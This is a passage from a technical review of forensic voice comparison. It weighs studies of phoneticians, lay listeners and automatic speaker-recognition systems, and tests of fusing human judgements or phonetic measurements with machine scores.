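In *A single test pair does not a method validation make* (2023), Morrison objected to the small number of recordings. Kirchhübel and colleagues replied that they had meant the pair as one item in a portfolio of different accents, recording types and durations that each practitioner builds up over a career. In *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists*, they wrote that a single comparison takes them at least ten hours, so 100 same-speaker and 100 different-speaker tests would take 2,000 hours,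 or 50 working weeks. A new type of case might require another set of tests.

Their arithmetic explains the lack of data, but a small portfolio is still uninformative. An expert who made no mistakes in 20 different-speaker tests would have spent 200 hours on them, and the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred tests without a mistake would lower that limit to 3% but take 1,000 hours. Kirchhübel and colleagues also say that many case recordings are too poor for software, and that without phoneticians such cases would go unanalysed. This may be true, but it gives a court no measure of how often a phonetician is right about a poor recording.

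Other exercises have produced few usable figures. The Netherlands Forensic Institute once helped organise one in which practitioners from several countries compared the voices in twelve recordings. They spent between 28 and 120 hours on it, 65 on average. The organiser said it was not a proficiency test and that the published results could not be used to assess individual analysts. German police laboratories have compared their work for years, and the European network ENFSI runs similar exercises, usually without naming the analysts. When Kirchhübel asked to take part, ENFSI's speech and audio group told her it did not admit private practitioners. Commercial providers of proficiency tests had little interest in such a small field. An international association of forensic phoneticians tried to start competency exercises in 2015 and 2016, but very few UK practitioners took part.

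By 2023, very little evidence had been published on how often phoneticians reach the right conclusion, and none of these exercises gives an error rate that a court could apply to a case like the drug call.

### Lay listeners against one system

Researchers know far more about lay listeners, who are easier to recruit than experts and need minutes instead of hours for a comparison. Lay listeners also matter to courts, because judges and jurors sometimes compare the voices themselves. In common-law countries, expert evidence is admissible only if it can help them do better than they would unaided. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared lay listeners with E3FS3, the system from the Australian call-centre case.

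The listeners were 226 people recruited online, all with at least an undergraduate degree, who stood in for judges. They heard excerpts of about 15 seconds from the landline-and-interview benchmark on which the developers had already tested E3FS3. They judged 61 pairs of recordings of Australian men, 31 with the same speaker and 30 with different speakers. For each pair, they entered how many times more likely the voices' properties were if the speaker was the same than if the speakers were different, or vice versa.

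Of the 226 listeners, 169 relied on listening alone: 53 Australians, 61 North Americans and 55 Spanish speakers. The best of them had a Cllr of 0.51, worse than the system's 0.42, and 104 scored 1 or worse, which is no better than having no evidence. Familiarity with the language helped. Just over half of the English-language listeners scored 1 or worse, compared with three quarters of the Spanish speakers.

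A listener who distinguishes voices well can still have a poor Cllr, because the measure also depends on the size of the numbers they enter. A listener who is right about 80% of same-speaker pairs and 80% of different-speaker pairs would have a Cllr of 1.34 if they always entered 100 for their preferred answer. The same answers would give 0.72 if they always entered 4. Some people in the experiment did use one number for almost every pair. A reviewer suggested calibrating the listeners' answers to make the comparison fairer, but Basu and colleagues declined because judges' answers are not calibrated in practice. That is reasonable for the legal question, but the percentage of correct answers is a more useful measure of how well people hear. The system also came first on that measure, with 87% correct.

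People were also poor judges of their own ability. Most of the Australian participants overestimated how many pairs they would get right. About half of them rated themselves lower after the experiment, even though nobody had told them their results.

The remaining 57 listeners, all North Americans, also saw the system's likelihood ratio for each pair. They did considerably better than the North Americans who only listened, but none had a lower Cllr than the system alone. The lowest Cllr values, down to 0.43, came from people who stayed close to the system's likelihood ratios. One person got 89% of the answers right, which was more than the system did.

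More than 90% of those who only listened leaned more towards "different speakers" than the system did. In the second part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Weber and colleagues (2023) used 58 of the pairs to test whether this was because a noisy telephone line and an echoing room make one man sound like two. They warned one new group about the effect of the recording conditions, and gave other groups clean recordings of the same speech. The warning did not reduce the bias, and the bias was, if anything, stronger with clean recordings.

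Clean sound made people more accurate, but it helped the system more. The best listener, an Australian, reached a Cllr of 0.23, while the system reached 0.10. However, the best listener made only two mistakes in 58 pairs, and the system made one. Basu and colleagues also cite experiments in which people sorted 30 short clips by speaker. The clips came from two speakers, but the median number of speakers people thought they heard ranged from 4 to 14, depending on the voices.

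A tendency to hear two speakers would favour the defence. But these listeners knew nothing about a case, and a juror who sees the defendant in the dock may be inclined to hear one speaker instead.

Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) tested groups in the third part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* because juries decide together. Australians met by video call, first answered individually, and then discussed each pair until they agreed on a number. The researchers analysed 23 groups of 5 to 12 people, only one of which had the full 12. Each group judged 12 pairs.

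The groups did better than individuals, and better than an average of their own members' first answers. The system had a lower Cllr than 18 of the 23 groups, but the best group scored 0.38 against the system's 0.60. When judged by errors alone, the system beat only about half of the groups. If an answer of exactly 1 counts as an error, 13 groups did worse than the system, 8 did equally well and 2 did better. If such answers are left out, 10 groups did worse, 5 did equally well and 8 did better.

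The system was at a disadvantage because Bali and colleagues spread the 12 pairs evenly across the range of its earlier results, which included more of its bad results than a random draw would have. Random draws of the same size most often gave a Cllr of about 0.41. The listeners were also at a disadvantage because the video call compressed the sound. With 12 pairs, one answer changes an error rate by about eight percentage points, so the group results are much less certain than those for individuals.

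All three studies used the same system and the same small pool of Australian men. Some of the researchers had helped to build the system, as in the call-centre validation. However, other work supports the main result. In a study reviewed by Basu and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues tested British listeners on southern British English. Even after calibration, the listeners' pooled answers had a Cllr of 0.69, compared with 0.26 for a neural system. Individual listeners' equal error rates ranged from 13% to 67%.

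### Short clips and changes of speaking style

People can outperform software under other conditions. Afshan, Kreiman and Alwan (2020), in *Speaker discrimination in humans and machines*, played clips of about three seconds to 30 listeners, 24 of them native speakers of English. The voices belonged to 40 American women, who read sentences aloud or chatted on the telephone with a friend or relative. The software was a neural system of the same general type as E3FS3. The table gives equal error rates, and the software's figures are for the pairs that the native listeners heard.

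| Speech in the two clips | Native listeners | Software | Non-native listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read aloud | 6.96% | 14.35% | 12.39% |
| Both conversation | 15.12% | 19.87% | 23.22% |
| One of each | 20.68% | 21.78% | 31.46% |

Native listeners were clearly better than the software when the speaking style was the same. When it differed, as it usually does between a criminal's call and a police interview, their lead shrank to about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment by the same group, which compared read speech with the exaggerated speech people use with pets, error rates were higher, at 39% for listeners and 44% for the software.

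The short clips probably explain part of the difference from the courtroom studies. Software has little to work with in three seconds of speech, as the tests by Wang and colleagues showed. The speakers were also in a sound booth, so no noise or echo confused the listeners. Afshan and colleagues calibrated and tested on the same answers, which may make both sides' results look somewhat better than they should.

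Native listeners did better on same-speaker pairs and the software on different-speaker pairs. The listeners also had trouble with different women's voices than the software did. If phoneticians and current software differ in the same way, a phonetician's second opinion could be useful even when the software is more accurate on average.

### Why lay results do not carry over to phoneticians

The lay experiments do not measure what a phonetician does. A listener in the first courtroom study had up to two hours for 61 pairs, or about two minutes each, whereas phoneticians spend at least ten hours on a comparison. They transcribe and measure the speech, choose comparable passages and consult research on the accent. They can also refuse to make a comparison. In the English case *R v Flynn*, phoneticians said that the recordings were too poor to compare, although police officers had been willing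 to identify the voices.

Training can greatly improve accuracy in related work such as fingerprint comparison. Bali and colleagues cite an experiment in which fingerprint experts wrongly matched prints from different people 2.8% of the time, compared with 60% for novices. Taking the most common answer among three experts reduced their false matches to zero and their missed matches from 15% to 4%. Among novices, the same procedure increased false matches to 71%. Although comparing fingerprints differs from comparing voices, these results are a reason not to treat experts as only slightly better than laypeople. They also give some reason to think an independent check by a colleague is worth the expense.

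A few studies have directly compared people with software at recognizing voices. In 2010 and 2012, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran evaluations of speaker recognition with human help. Groups of lay listeners did worse than automatic systems, and the pooled answers of one group had a Cllr of 1 even after calibration. Practitioners who used auditory-acoustic methods did better. Basu and colleagues cite one result in which these practitioners matched an automatic system's error rate and another in which they had a lower equal error rate.

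These figures are the most favourable to phoneticians, but they should be read with caution. The organisers picked difficult pairs, and in 2010 they chose different-speaker pairs on which several earlier automatic systems had failed. Most participants in 2010 answered only 15 pairs, so one answer could change an error rate by almost seven percentage points. The software was also several generations older than today's. The results suggest that trained phoneticians are better than laypeople at this task, but not that they would be as accurate as a current system on ordinary case recordings.

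We can't assume that training removes the weaknesses of lay listeners. Phoneticians may also lean towards one answer, use "moderately strong" for evidence that deserves less, or let knowledge of the police case influence them. A test would need enough pairs of recordings to show such patterns. The recordings from the first courtroom study are public, so phoneticians could take the same test as the lay listeners. At ten hours a pair, each phonetician would need 120 hours for the 12 pairs that the groups judged, and more than 600 hours for all 61 pairs.

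## Tests that combined listeners' judgements with machine scores

A listener who is less accurate than the software can still improve its results if the two tend to make errors on different pairs of voices. Researchers have tested this by giving people and software the same recordings and combining their answers, a step called fusion. Most listeners in these tests were laypeople.

### How fusion works

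Fusion extends calibration by logistic regression, adding a term to the equation for each further score. Bousquet and Rouvier (2026), in *Entropy-aware logistic regression for fusion of large-scale speaker recognition systems*, give the standard formula. For one machine score and one listener's rating, it becomes:

ln(odds of same speaker) = β₀ + β₁ × machine score + β₂ × listener's rating

The analyst fits the formula to pairs whose speakers are known, choosing the β weights that make the known answers most probable. If same-speaker and different-speaker pairs count equally in this step, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the formula gives a log likelihood ratio.

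In the calibration example, the software gave the drug call a likelihood ratio of 20. If a listener independently arrives at a well-calibrated ratio of 4, the two multiply to 80. If the listener arrives at 1/4, the result is 5. But multiplying counts the same evidence twice if the listener reacts to the same properties of the voice as the software. Logistic regression deals with this by learning lower weights.

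How much a listener can improve on the software depends on this overlap. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the equal error rate is 6.7% for the software and 22.7% for the listener. If their scores are uncorrelated among same-speaker pairs and among different-speaker pairs, the best combination has an equal error rate of 4.7%, almost a third lower than the software's alone. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the best weight for the listener is zero and the rate stays at 6.7%.

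The weights are also the same for every pair, whatever the quality of the recordings. Bousquet and Rouvier, who combine only machine scores, consider this a weakness. When they sorted comparisons by how reliable a network's output was likely to be, its equal error rate was 6.35% in the least reliable tenth and 1.27% in the most reliable. A listener's reliability probably varies too, for example between familiar and unfamiliar accents, and a single weight can't reflect that.

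### The NIST tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has evaluated speaker recognition software since 1996, under rules that forbid listening to the recordings. In 2010 it added a pilot test called Human Assisted Speaker Recognition to study how human experts could use the software effectively. Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2010), in *Human Assisted Speaker Recognition (HASR) in NIST SRE10*, described this question as much discussed but little tested.

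Anyone could take part, from forensic experts to novices. An entry could come from one listener, a panel, or any mixture of people and software. Fifteen organisations from six countries submitted 20 entries for a set of 15 pairs of recordings. Six of these organisations also submitted a total of eight entries for a set of 150 pairs, which included the first 15. Each pair consisted of a telephone call, in which the speaker sometimes talked unusually loudly or softly, and an interview recorded with a room microphone. Participants could replay the recordings as often as they liked, but had to answer each pair before receiving the next.

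NIST wanted difficult pairs and tried out the selection on older data. Fourteen volunteers judged 15 pairs drawn from speakers whom several automatic systems had confused. They wrongly answered "same speaker" for more than 36% of the different-speaker pairs and "different speakers" for more than 18% of the same-speaker pairs. NIST concluded that even 15 pairs could be a meaningful test. It knew that so few pairs had limited statistical value, but several organisations were reluctant to do more.

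For the real test, an automatic system compared all possible combinations of speakers. NIST kept 37 pairs of different people whose recordings repeatedly scored in the top 1%, then listened to them and chose the nine that sounded most alike. It also took the 30 same-speaker pairs with the lowest scores and chose the six that sounded most different. For the other 135 pairs, NIST relied mainly on the automatic scores. It used a looser threshold for different speakers and picked their recordings at random. It listened only to remove anomalous recordings.

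The 20 entries each judged the 15 pairs in the small set, and 133 of their 300 answers were wrong. They missed 46 of 120 same-speaker matches and wrongly matched different speakers in 87 of 180 comparisons. Always answering "different speakers" would have produced six errors. Eight entries made fewer errors than that, one made the same number and eleven made more. The best entry made two errors, and one entry answered "same speaker" for all 15 pairs.

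The large set gave similar results. The eight entries made 28, 39, 62, 62, 69, 70, 72 and 77 errors on the 150 pairs. Always answering "different speakers" would have produced 51 errors, and only two entries did better. Participants could not have planned to use this strategy because they did not know how many pairs were of each kind, but the comparison shows how little information most of the answers contained.

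Greenberg and colleagues found that the entries did not compare favourably with the leading automatic systems on these pairs. Martin and Greenberg (2010), in *Human Assisted Speaker Recognition in NIST 2010 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, saw no evidence that human expertise had contributed to performance. They added that nobody had investigated easier pairs and that the numbers were small. For example, an entry with two errors out of 15 could have a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 40% on pairs like those tested.

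NIST repeated the test in 2012, with 20 pairs in the small set and 200 in the large one. The repeat confirmed that combining human expertise with software was a substantial challenge, according to NIST's web page *Human Assisted Speaker Recognition* (2011, later updated). In a NIST presentation also titled *Human Assisted Speaker Recognition*, Greenberg, Martin and Przybocki (2012) concluded that the assumption that humans outperform machines needed qualifying. They also warned that strong machine performance did not mean the software was ready for any particular use.

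### What hard pairs can and cannot show

NIST chose different-speaker pairs that the software scored high and same-speaker pairs that it scored low, which reversed the usual meaning of the scores. The system used for the selection would do badly on these pairs, as would similar systems to some extent. A listener who simply contradicted the software could look helpful. Weights suited to these pairs would have to be learned from similar pairs, and they would not suit casework.

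The small set also put the listeners at a disadvantage, because NIST had chosen the pairs partly by ear. Of the 20 entries, 15 wrongly matched one pair of recordings from different speakers. Engineers at Brno University of Technology later ran two automatic systems on the same 15 pairs. Both systems wrongly matched that pair too, one of them with its second-highest score. One system made five errors and the other made four, but they agreed on only ten of the pairs.

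The results from the large set are harder to reconcile with the expectation that listeners can correct the software's errors. NIST chose most of those pairs because they were difficult for a machine, not because they sounded confusing, yet people still did worse than the leading automatic systems. Voices that software rates as similar may often sound similar to people as well.

Hard pairs have some relevance to forensic work, since investigators tend to submit voices that already sound alike. But NIST chose same-speaker pairs that sounded different, and investigators have no reason to pick out a suspect because he sounds unlike the caller. The error rates are therefore of little use for predicting errors in ordinary cases. The totals also don't measure what people added to the software, because some entries used listening alone and NIST did not require the others to submit a version without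 the human contribution.

### Individual entries

The entry closest to forensic practice came from the US Secret Service, which provided an expert analyst, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which provided the software. *USSS-MITLL 2010 Human Assisted Speaker Recognition* (Schwartz, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) describes a procedure adapted from Secret Service casework. The analyst transcribed the speech, marked how the speakers pronounced particular sounds, examined intonation and word use, and then listened critically once more. Each pair took about eight hours of human and machine time, so the team completed only the small set in the eight weeks allowed.

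The analyst then scored the voices between 0.3, for highly dissimilar, and 0.9, for a shared combination of features that other speakers were very unlikely to have. The software's score ran from 0 to 1. The team combined the two as follows:

combined score = w × analyst's score + (1 − w) × software's score

A result above 0.5 meant "same speaker". An expert chose the weight w for each pair, based on confidence in the human analysis and on how well the software suited the recordings. The team kept w at 0.5 or above because it knew NIST had picked difficult pairs.

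This flexibility addresses the problem of fixed weights, but it means the expert's choice of weight can change the answer. Suppose the analyst gives a pair 0.7 and the software gives it 0.2. If the analyst's score has a weight of 0.5, the combined score is 0.45 and the answer is "different speakers", but raising that weight to 0.7 brings the combined score to 0.55 and changes the answer to "same speaker". Logistic regression fixes the weights before anyone sees the case, so a laboratory can test them. A weight chosen for each case is another expert judgement, so the laboratory would have to test the person choosing it.

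The analyst alone missed two of the six same-speaker pairs, the software missed three, and the submitted combination missed two. The analyst and the software made some of their errors on different pairs, so a better combination was possible. A version revised after the test missed none, but its developers already knew the answers. Schwartz and colleagues warned against using the test to draw conclusions about forensic accuracy or about how people compare with machines.

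Shen, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing The Speaker Recognition Performance Of Naive Listeners Using Mechanical Turk*, gave the same 15 pairs to 432 people on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers earned 33 cents a pair and had to answer questions about the content, which raised the average time per pair from under two minutes to seven. Shen and colleagues put each person's ratings on a common scale and averaged them. The averages produced six or seven errors, depending on the rating scale, compared with 6.6 for the average NIST entry and one for the laboratory's best automatic system.

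The data don't support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that a vote among untrained listeners could match forensic experts. The NIST average covered all the entries, including those from novices. The researchers also set the threshold for the vote to minimise errors on the same pairs they were scoring. Even then, on each of two of the three rating scales, the vote missed five of the six same-speaker pairs and made six errors in total, as many as always answering "different speakers" would have produced.

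Kahn, Audibert and colleagues in Avignon compared listeners with different amounts of experience in *Speaker verification by inexperienced and experienced listeners vs. speaker verification system* (2011) and found no significant difference between the two groups. The pair of voices mattered far more, since between 3% and 90% of answers were correct depending on which two different speakers people heard. The decisions of listeners and software complemented each other to some extent. The recordings were difficult, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that experience doesn't help.

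Other researchers pooled the judgements of several listeners. Ramos, Franco-Pedroso and Gonzalez-Rodriguez (2011) used separate recordings to calibrate a lay panel's scores, so that the panel's answers in the 2010 test could serve as likelihood ratios. In *Approaching human listener accuracy with modern speaker verification*, Hautamäki, Kinnunen and colleagues (2010) had 36 people in Australia, Finland and Singapore listen to recordings from an earlier NIST evaluation. The listeners' combined answers had an error rate of 22%, compared with 20% for the software. Because their accuracy was so similar, the listeners and the software are good candidates for fusion if their errors differ.

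### The Brno engineers

In 2012 the Brno team entered the small set with ten listeners and one automatic system. Matějka, Glembek and colleagues report in *BUT HASR'12 EXPERIENCE* that most of the listeners were engineers from their own group and none was a native English speaker. The listeners rated each pair from −5 to 5. The team had too little data to learn weights, so it averaged the listeners' ratings with the software's score.

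The average and the software were each right on 14 of the 20 pairs, or 70%. Two of the average's six errors came from values that the team rounded to zero and counted as "same speaker". Counting them as "different speakers" would have raised the accuracy to 80%, so in a test this small the rounding rule affected the result more than the ten listeners did.

The average also combined judgements that were not independent, because the listeners could see the software's scores and knew that NIST had chosen pairs that were difficult for software. Matějka and colleagues thought this knowledge made the listeners more inclined to reject the software's answer when the two recordings differed greatly in quality.

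One listener, a developer of speaker recognition software, was right on 16 of the 18 pairs he judged. He started from the software's score and considered how the noise, volume and microphones might have distorted it. He then compared short passages of speech, preferably containing the same word. This method is closer to expert review of a machine result than to a separate analysis of the voices. His result is worth following up, but the best of ten people tested on 18 pairs will usually seem more accurate than he is, and three of his colleagues were right only half the time.

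### Fusion on pairs that nobody picked for difficulty

In later experiments, researchers did not deliberately select pairs that had fooled a machine, and they used logistic regression to learn the weights. In Afshan and colleagues' experiment with three-second clips, native listeners were at least as accurate as the software. Hughes, Llamas and Kettig tested a situation closer to casework in *Eliciting and evaluating likelihood ratios for speaker recognition by human listeners* (2022), and the software was far more accurate than the listeners. They ran a larger follow-up test in 2025. The table gives equal error rates.

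| Test | Listeners | Software | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afshan and colleagues, both clips read aloud | 6.96% | 14.35% | 4.92% |
| Afshan and colleagues, both conversation | 15.12% | 19.87% | 11.20% |
| Afshan and colleagues, one of each | 20.68% | 21.78% | 16.39% |
| Hughes and colleagues, 2022 | 26.67% | 4.44% | 4.44% |
| Hughes and colleagues, 2025 | 23.55% | 10.89% | 10.89% |

Combining listeners' judgements with machine scores improved results in all three of Afshan and colleagues' conditions. For clips read aloud, it reduced Cllr from 0.26 for the listeners alone to 0.17. Non-native listeners were less accurate, but adding their answers still lowered the software's equal error rate on read clips from 13.95% to 5.69%. Afshan and colleagues learned and tested the weights on the same pairs, so these gains are probably somewhat exaggerated.

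For the 2022 test, Hughes and colleagues used 45 same-speaker and 45 different-speaker pairs of young men with a standard southern English accent. Each pair consisted of ten seconds from a telephone call and ten seconds from a mock police interview recorded in a studio. The 81 listeners had no forensic training, and each judged 30 pairs. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated first how typical the telephone voice was of its accent, then how similar the interview voice was to the telephone voice.

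Hughes and colleagues took the median of each rating across listeners, divided similarity by typicality to get a rough likelihood ratio, and then calibrated the results. They also calculated a ratio for each listener and averaged the ratios, but a few extreme answers distorted the averages, and the equal error rate rose to 64%.

With medians, the listeners' Cllr was 0.76 and that of the software, a commercial neural system, was 0.26. Basu and colleagues cite 0.69 for the listeners, but that figure comes from a direct question about whether the speakers were the same, which leaves out typicality. Fusing the listeners' judgements with the software's scores left the equal error rate unchanged and improved Cllr only marginally.

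The test was too small to show whether the listeners improved on the software alone. Under the bell-curve assumption, fully independent listeners of this accuracy would lower the software's equal error rate from 4.4% to about 3.5%. With 45 pairs of each kind, that is a difference of less than half a pair, so the rate could have stayed the same even if the listeners had something to add.

Hughes and colleagues placed more weight on the results for individual pairs. The software gave four misleading likelihood ratios, three that wrongly supported the same-speaker hypothesis and one that wrongly supported the different-speaker hypothesis. In each case, the listeners either supported the right answer or were wrong by much less, and fusion weakened the misleading results. They argue that this matters in court because the evidence there concerns one pair rather than an average over many.

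Suppose the software wrongly gives a different-speaker pair a ratio of 50, and the listeners' weighted contribution is 1/3. The combined ratio of about 17 is still wrong, but its Cllr penalty falls from 5.7 to 4.1. The same disagreement about a same-speaker pair would weaken a correct result, raising its penalty by only about 0.06. However, the software had 86 correct results and four misleading ones, so these small increases can together offset much of the improvement.

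The four pairs are also less remarkable than they seem, because Hughes and colleagues examined them only after the software had got them wrong. Any judge who is better than chance and doesn't share the software's weaknesses will tend to disagree with it on such pairs. The lack of any correlation between the listeners' likelihood ratios and the software's, within either kind of pair, is more informative. It suggests that the listeners and the software respond to different properties of speech, which is when a weaker judge can help.

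### The 2025 test with regional accents

Hughes, Llamas and Kettig (2025), in *Human and automatic voice comparison with regionally variable speech samples*, added men from Newcastle and Middlesbrough, two places in north-east England whose accents outsiders often confuse. Each of the 896 British listeners judged eight of the 120 pairs. Fusion again left the equal error rate unchanged, but this time it made Cllr slightly worse, raising it from 0.48 to 0.52. With the right weights, extra information should not make the result worse, but logistic regression has to estimate the weights from a limited number of pairs, and the error from a poor estimate can outweigh the benefit of adding a weak judge.

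The listeners' judgements again reduced some of the software's errors. Of the five same-speaker pairs for which the software gave misleading results, the listeners supported the right answer for three, and their errors on the other two were about a tenth as large as the software's. Results for different-speaker pairs were more mixed. Combining the two methods also weakened the evidence on average, whether it favoured the same speaker or different speakers.

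Combining listeners' judgements with the software's scores improved on the software alone only when a speaker with marked Newcastle features was paired with one who had marked Middlesbrough features. For these pairs, listeners and software each had an equal error rate of 6.67%, and combining them reduced it to zero. Cllr fell from 0.28 to 0.21. When the local features were faint or absent, the listeners' equal error rate was 33.33% and combining did not help.

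Only 15 pairs had marked accents, so 6.67% was a single different-speaker pair. The screen also told the listeners which accent the telephone speaker had, which an investigator might not know. The result is still plausible, since people notice a clear difference in accent, while the software seems to treat it as just one more difference in sound.

To see what good listeners could add, Hughes and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 58 listeners whose scores had perfectly separated their three same-speaker pairs from their five different-speaker pairs. On the 104 pairs these listeners had judged, fusion lowered the software's Cllr from 0.37 to 0.277 but did not change the equal error rate. The analysis was exploratory and selected listeners partly for luck. If all 896 listeners had ranked their pairs at random, about 16 would have separated them perfectly.

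A laboratory would need to identify good listeners before they judge the case. Hughes and colleagues tried choosing people who had done well on other levels of the same online game, but none of these groups improved the software's results as much. Age, gender and place of upbringing did not predict success either.

Forensic training is the obvious alternative, but the only evidence for it here comes from one Secret Service analyst and 15 unusually difficult pairs of recordings. The software in that entry is also several generations old. An independent judge could still help a much better system. On the bell-curve assumption, the listener with an equal error rate of 22.7% would lower a system's rate from 1% to about 0.7%. Detecting such a small improvement would take thousands of pairs, and the analyst's method took eight hours per pair.

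## Tests that added phonetic and linguistic measurements to machine scores

Phoneticians also measure pitch, formants and voice quality, and the fusion formula can use one of these measurements instead of a lay listener's impressionistic rating of two voices. Several research groups have tried this to find out whether the measurements contain information about the speaker that the software's score lacks.

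### Redundant and complementary features

When an expert has both a machine score and a set of formant measurements, the combined likelihood ratio has two factors:

LR(score and formants) = LR(score) × LR(formants, given the score)

The second factor is calculated only from pairs of recordings with about the same machine score. Suppose the software gives the drug call and the police interview a likelihood ratio of 20, and the formants in the two recordings are close. If 80% of same-speaker pairs and 10% of different-speaker pairs have formants this close, the formants alone have a likelihood ratio of 8. But different speakers with such a high machine score probably have similar vocal tracts, so perhaps 70% of those pairs have formants this close, compared with 84% of same-speaker pairs with that score. The second factor is then 84 divided by 70, or 1.2, and the combined ratio is 24, rather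 than the 160 an expert would report after multiplying 20 by 8.

The formants in this example are largely redundant. A feature complements the software if it still separates same-speaker from different-speaker pairs when their machine scores are equal. Formants can therefore distinguish speakers well on their own but add almost nothing to the software.

How people produce speech suggests which features will be redundant. The vocal folds vibrate and make a buzz, which phoneticians call the source. The throat, mouth and nose filter this buzz, strengthening some frequencies (the formants) and weakening others. Traditional software describes the filter with cepstral coefficients. It measures the energy in a series of frequency bands, then describes the outline of that energy as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. The first dozen or so waves reproduce the broad peaks, including the formants, and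 leave out much of the fine detail from the vocal folds. Formants and cepstral coefficients therefore describe much the same shape.

Pitch and voice quality come mainly from the vocal folds and should overlap less with the software's measurements. Some overlap remains because a system that uses more coefficients also captures more of the sound produced by the vocal folds (Hughes, Cardoso and colleagues, 2023, *Speaker-specificity in speech production*). Word choice should overlap least, since the software does not analyse what people say.

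A complementary feature also has to differ between people and stay fairly stable within each person. In *The Role of Voice Source and Filter in Automatic Speaker Recognition*, Huang, Carignan and Schlittenlacher recorded 60 actors speaking normally and whispering, which removes the vibration of the vocal folds. They trained models on one kind of speech and tested them on the other. The models were still about five times as accurate as chance, which the researchers attribute to the vocal tract. But accuracy fell by more than half, so the vocal tract alone did not preserve most of it.

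### Formants

Hughes, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping across feature spaces in forensic voice comparison*, tested formants on 94 young men with a standard southern British accent. Each man took part in a mock police interview and a telephone call on the same day, and the researchers used a minute of high-quality vowel sounds from each. Their best cepstral system had an equal error rate of 3.23% and a Cllr of 0.146. The best formant system's figures were 6.45% and 0.255, so formants also distinguish speakers.

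The researchers then fused formant and cepstral systems in 24 combinations. The equal error rate fell in eight combinations, stayed the same in nine and rose in seven. The largest fall was 0.53 percentage points. Cllr fell by more than 0.01 in only four combinations. The test had 31 same-speaker pairs, so a single error changed the miss rate by more than three percentage points. A test of this size could have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

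In *Do Long-Term Acoustic-Phonetic Features and Mel-frequency Cepstral Coefficients...*, Chan and Wang (2024) used recordings closer to those in casework. The speakers were 75 Australian men who had each held a casual telephone conversation and a mock police interview in two sessions about two weeks apart. Each recording provided about 33 seconds of vowels. Chan and Wang randomly divided the men into training, test and reference groups 30 times. The table gives the average Cllr.

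| Features | Two conversations, two weeks apart | Conversation and interview, same session | Conversation and interview, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepstral coefficients | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Formants | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Voice quality | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Pitch | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Cepstral coefficients + formants | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Cepstral coefficients + voice quality | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
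| Cepstral coefficients + pitch | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| All four | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Chan and Wang conclude that the phonetic measurements brought no meaningful improvement. That is clearly right for pitch but may be too strict for formants in the last column, which is most like a real case. There, adding formants also lowered the average equal error rate from 8.12% to 5.88%. But each test group had only 25 men, so the difference amounts to about half of one same-speaker pair. Extra recordings might also help as much as extra measurements, as they did in Enzinger and Morrison's test of the tax calls.

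Averaging formants over a whole recording may discard some speaker-specific information. Chan and Wang cite the 2023 study by Hughes and colleagues, who measured how formants moved during the word "um" in studio recordings. Adding these measurements to a cepstral system improved it considerably. In an earlier study that Chan and Wang also cite, adding formant movements from one Mandarin vowel sequence, spoken by 60 women, brought no meaningful improvement. The results may depend on the sound chosen, the language and the number of speakers.

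In *Reviewing the performance of formants for Forensic Voice Comparison*, Fairclough, Brown and Kirchhübel found that the results of formant studies vary greatly. They also note that courts in Northern Ireland insist on formant analysis in voice comparison cases. If an expert there also ran automatic speaker recognition, agreement between the two results would be weaker confirmation than it seems, because both methods depend largely on the shape of the vocal tract.

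### Pitch and voice quality

In Gold and French's first survey, practitioners rated voice quality the most useful feature for telling speakers apart. Hughes, Cardoso and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Forensic Voice Comparison Using Long-Term Acoustic Measures of Laryngeal Voice Quality*, using recordings of 97 men from the same British collection as the 2017 study. Software measured pitch, noise in the voice, and how quickly energy falls off towards higher frequencies, which differs between breathy and creaky voices. These measurements alone gave an average equal error rate of 9.6% on studio recordings and about 13% on telephone recordings.

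The benefit of adding voice quality measurements to a cepstral system depended on the recording. The researchers repeated each test with 20 random divisions of the speakers. On studio recordings, the cepstral system alone had an equal error rate below 1% in every division, and adding voice quality improved results in five divisions, made no difference in ten and worsened them in five. On heavily compressed mobile phone recordings, adding voice quality improved results in 16 of the 20 divisions, lowering the equal error rate by an average of 70% in those 16.

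That percentage reflects a small change in the number of errors. The largest improvement was from 2.85% to 0.09%, which, with 33 men in each test group, is a difference of about one same-speaker pair. In one of the four divisions where fusion made results worse, the error rate rose from 0.38% to 2.37%. Both recordings in every pair had also passed through the same kind of channel, whereas in casework one is often a phone call and the other a direct recording.

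Michael Jessen and Canan Konrat of the German Federal Criminal Police Office tested whether vocal-fold features add information to the first three formants. They used recorded telephone conversations of 23 German-speaking men from real cases and reported the results at IAFPA 2026, the annual conference of the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics. They did not test whether vocal-fold features add information to automatic speaker recognition.

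The most successful addition was cepstral peak prominence, which reflects how clearly the regular vibration of the vocal folds stands out from noise. When Jessen and Konrat used formants from all vowels, adding this measurement lowered the equal error rate in seven of eight versions of the statistical model. Cllr improved in only two of the eight, by at most 0.04. In the version with the lowest equal error rate, that rate fell from 14.3% to 9.0%, but Cllr worsened slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66.

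A larger set of six vocal-fold measurements was less reliable. In one version, it raised Cllr from 0.63 to 1.16, which is worse than having no evidence. Jessen and Konrat suspect that a few same-speaker pairs received likelihood ratios far below 1. In a test with 23 same-speaker pairs, a single ratio of 1/1000 would add about 0.2 to Cllr. For a court, the higher Cllr matters more than the lower error rate.

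### Why mismatch tends to reduce the gains

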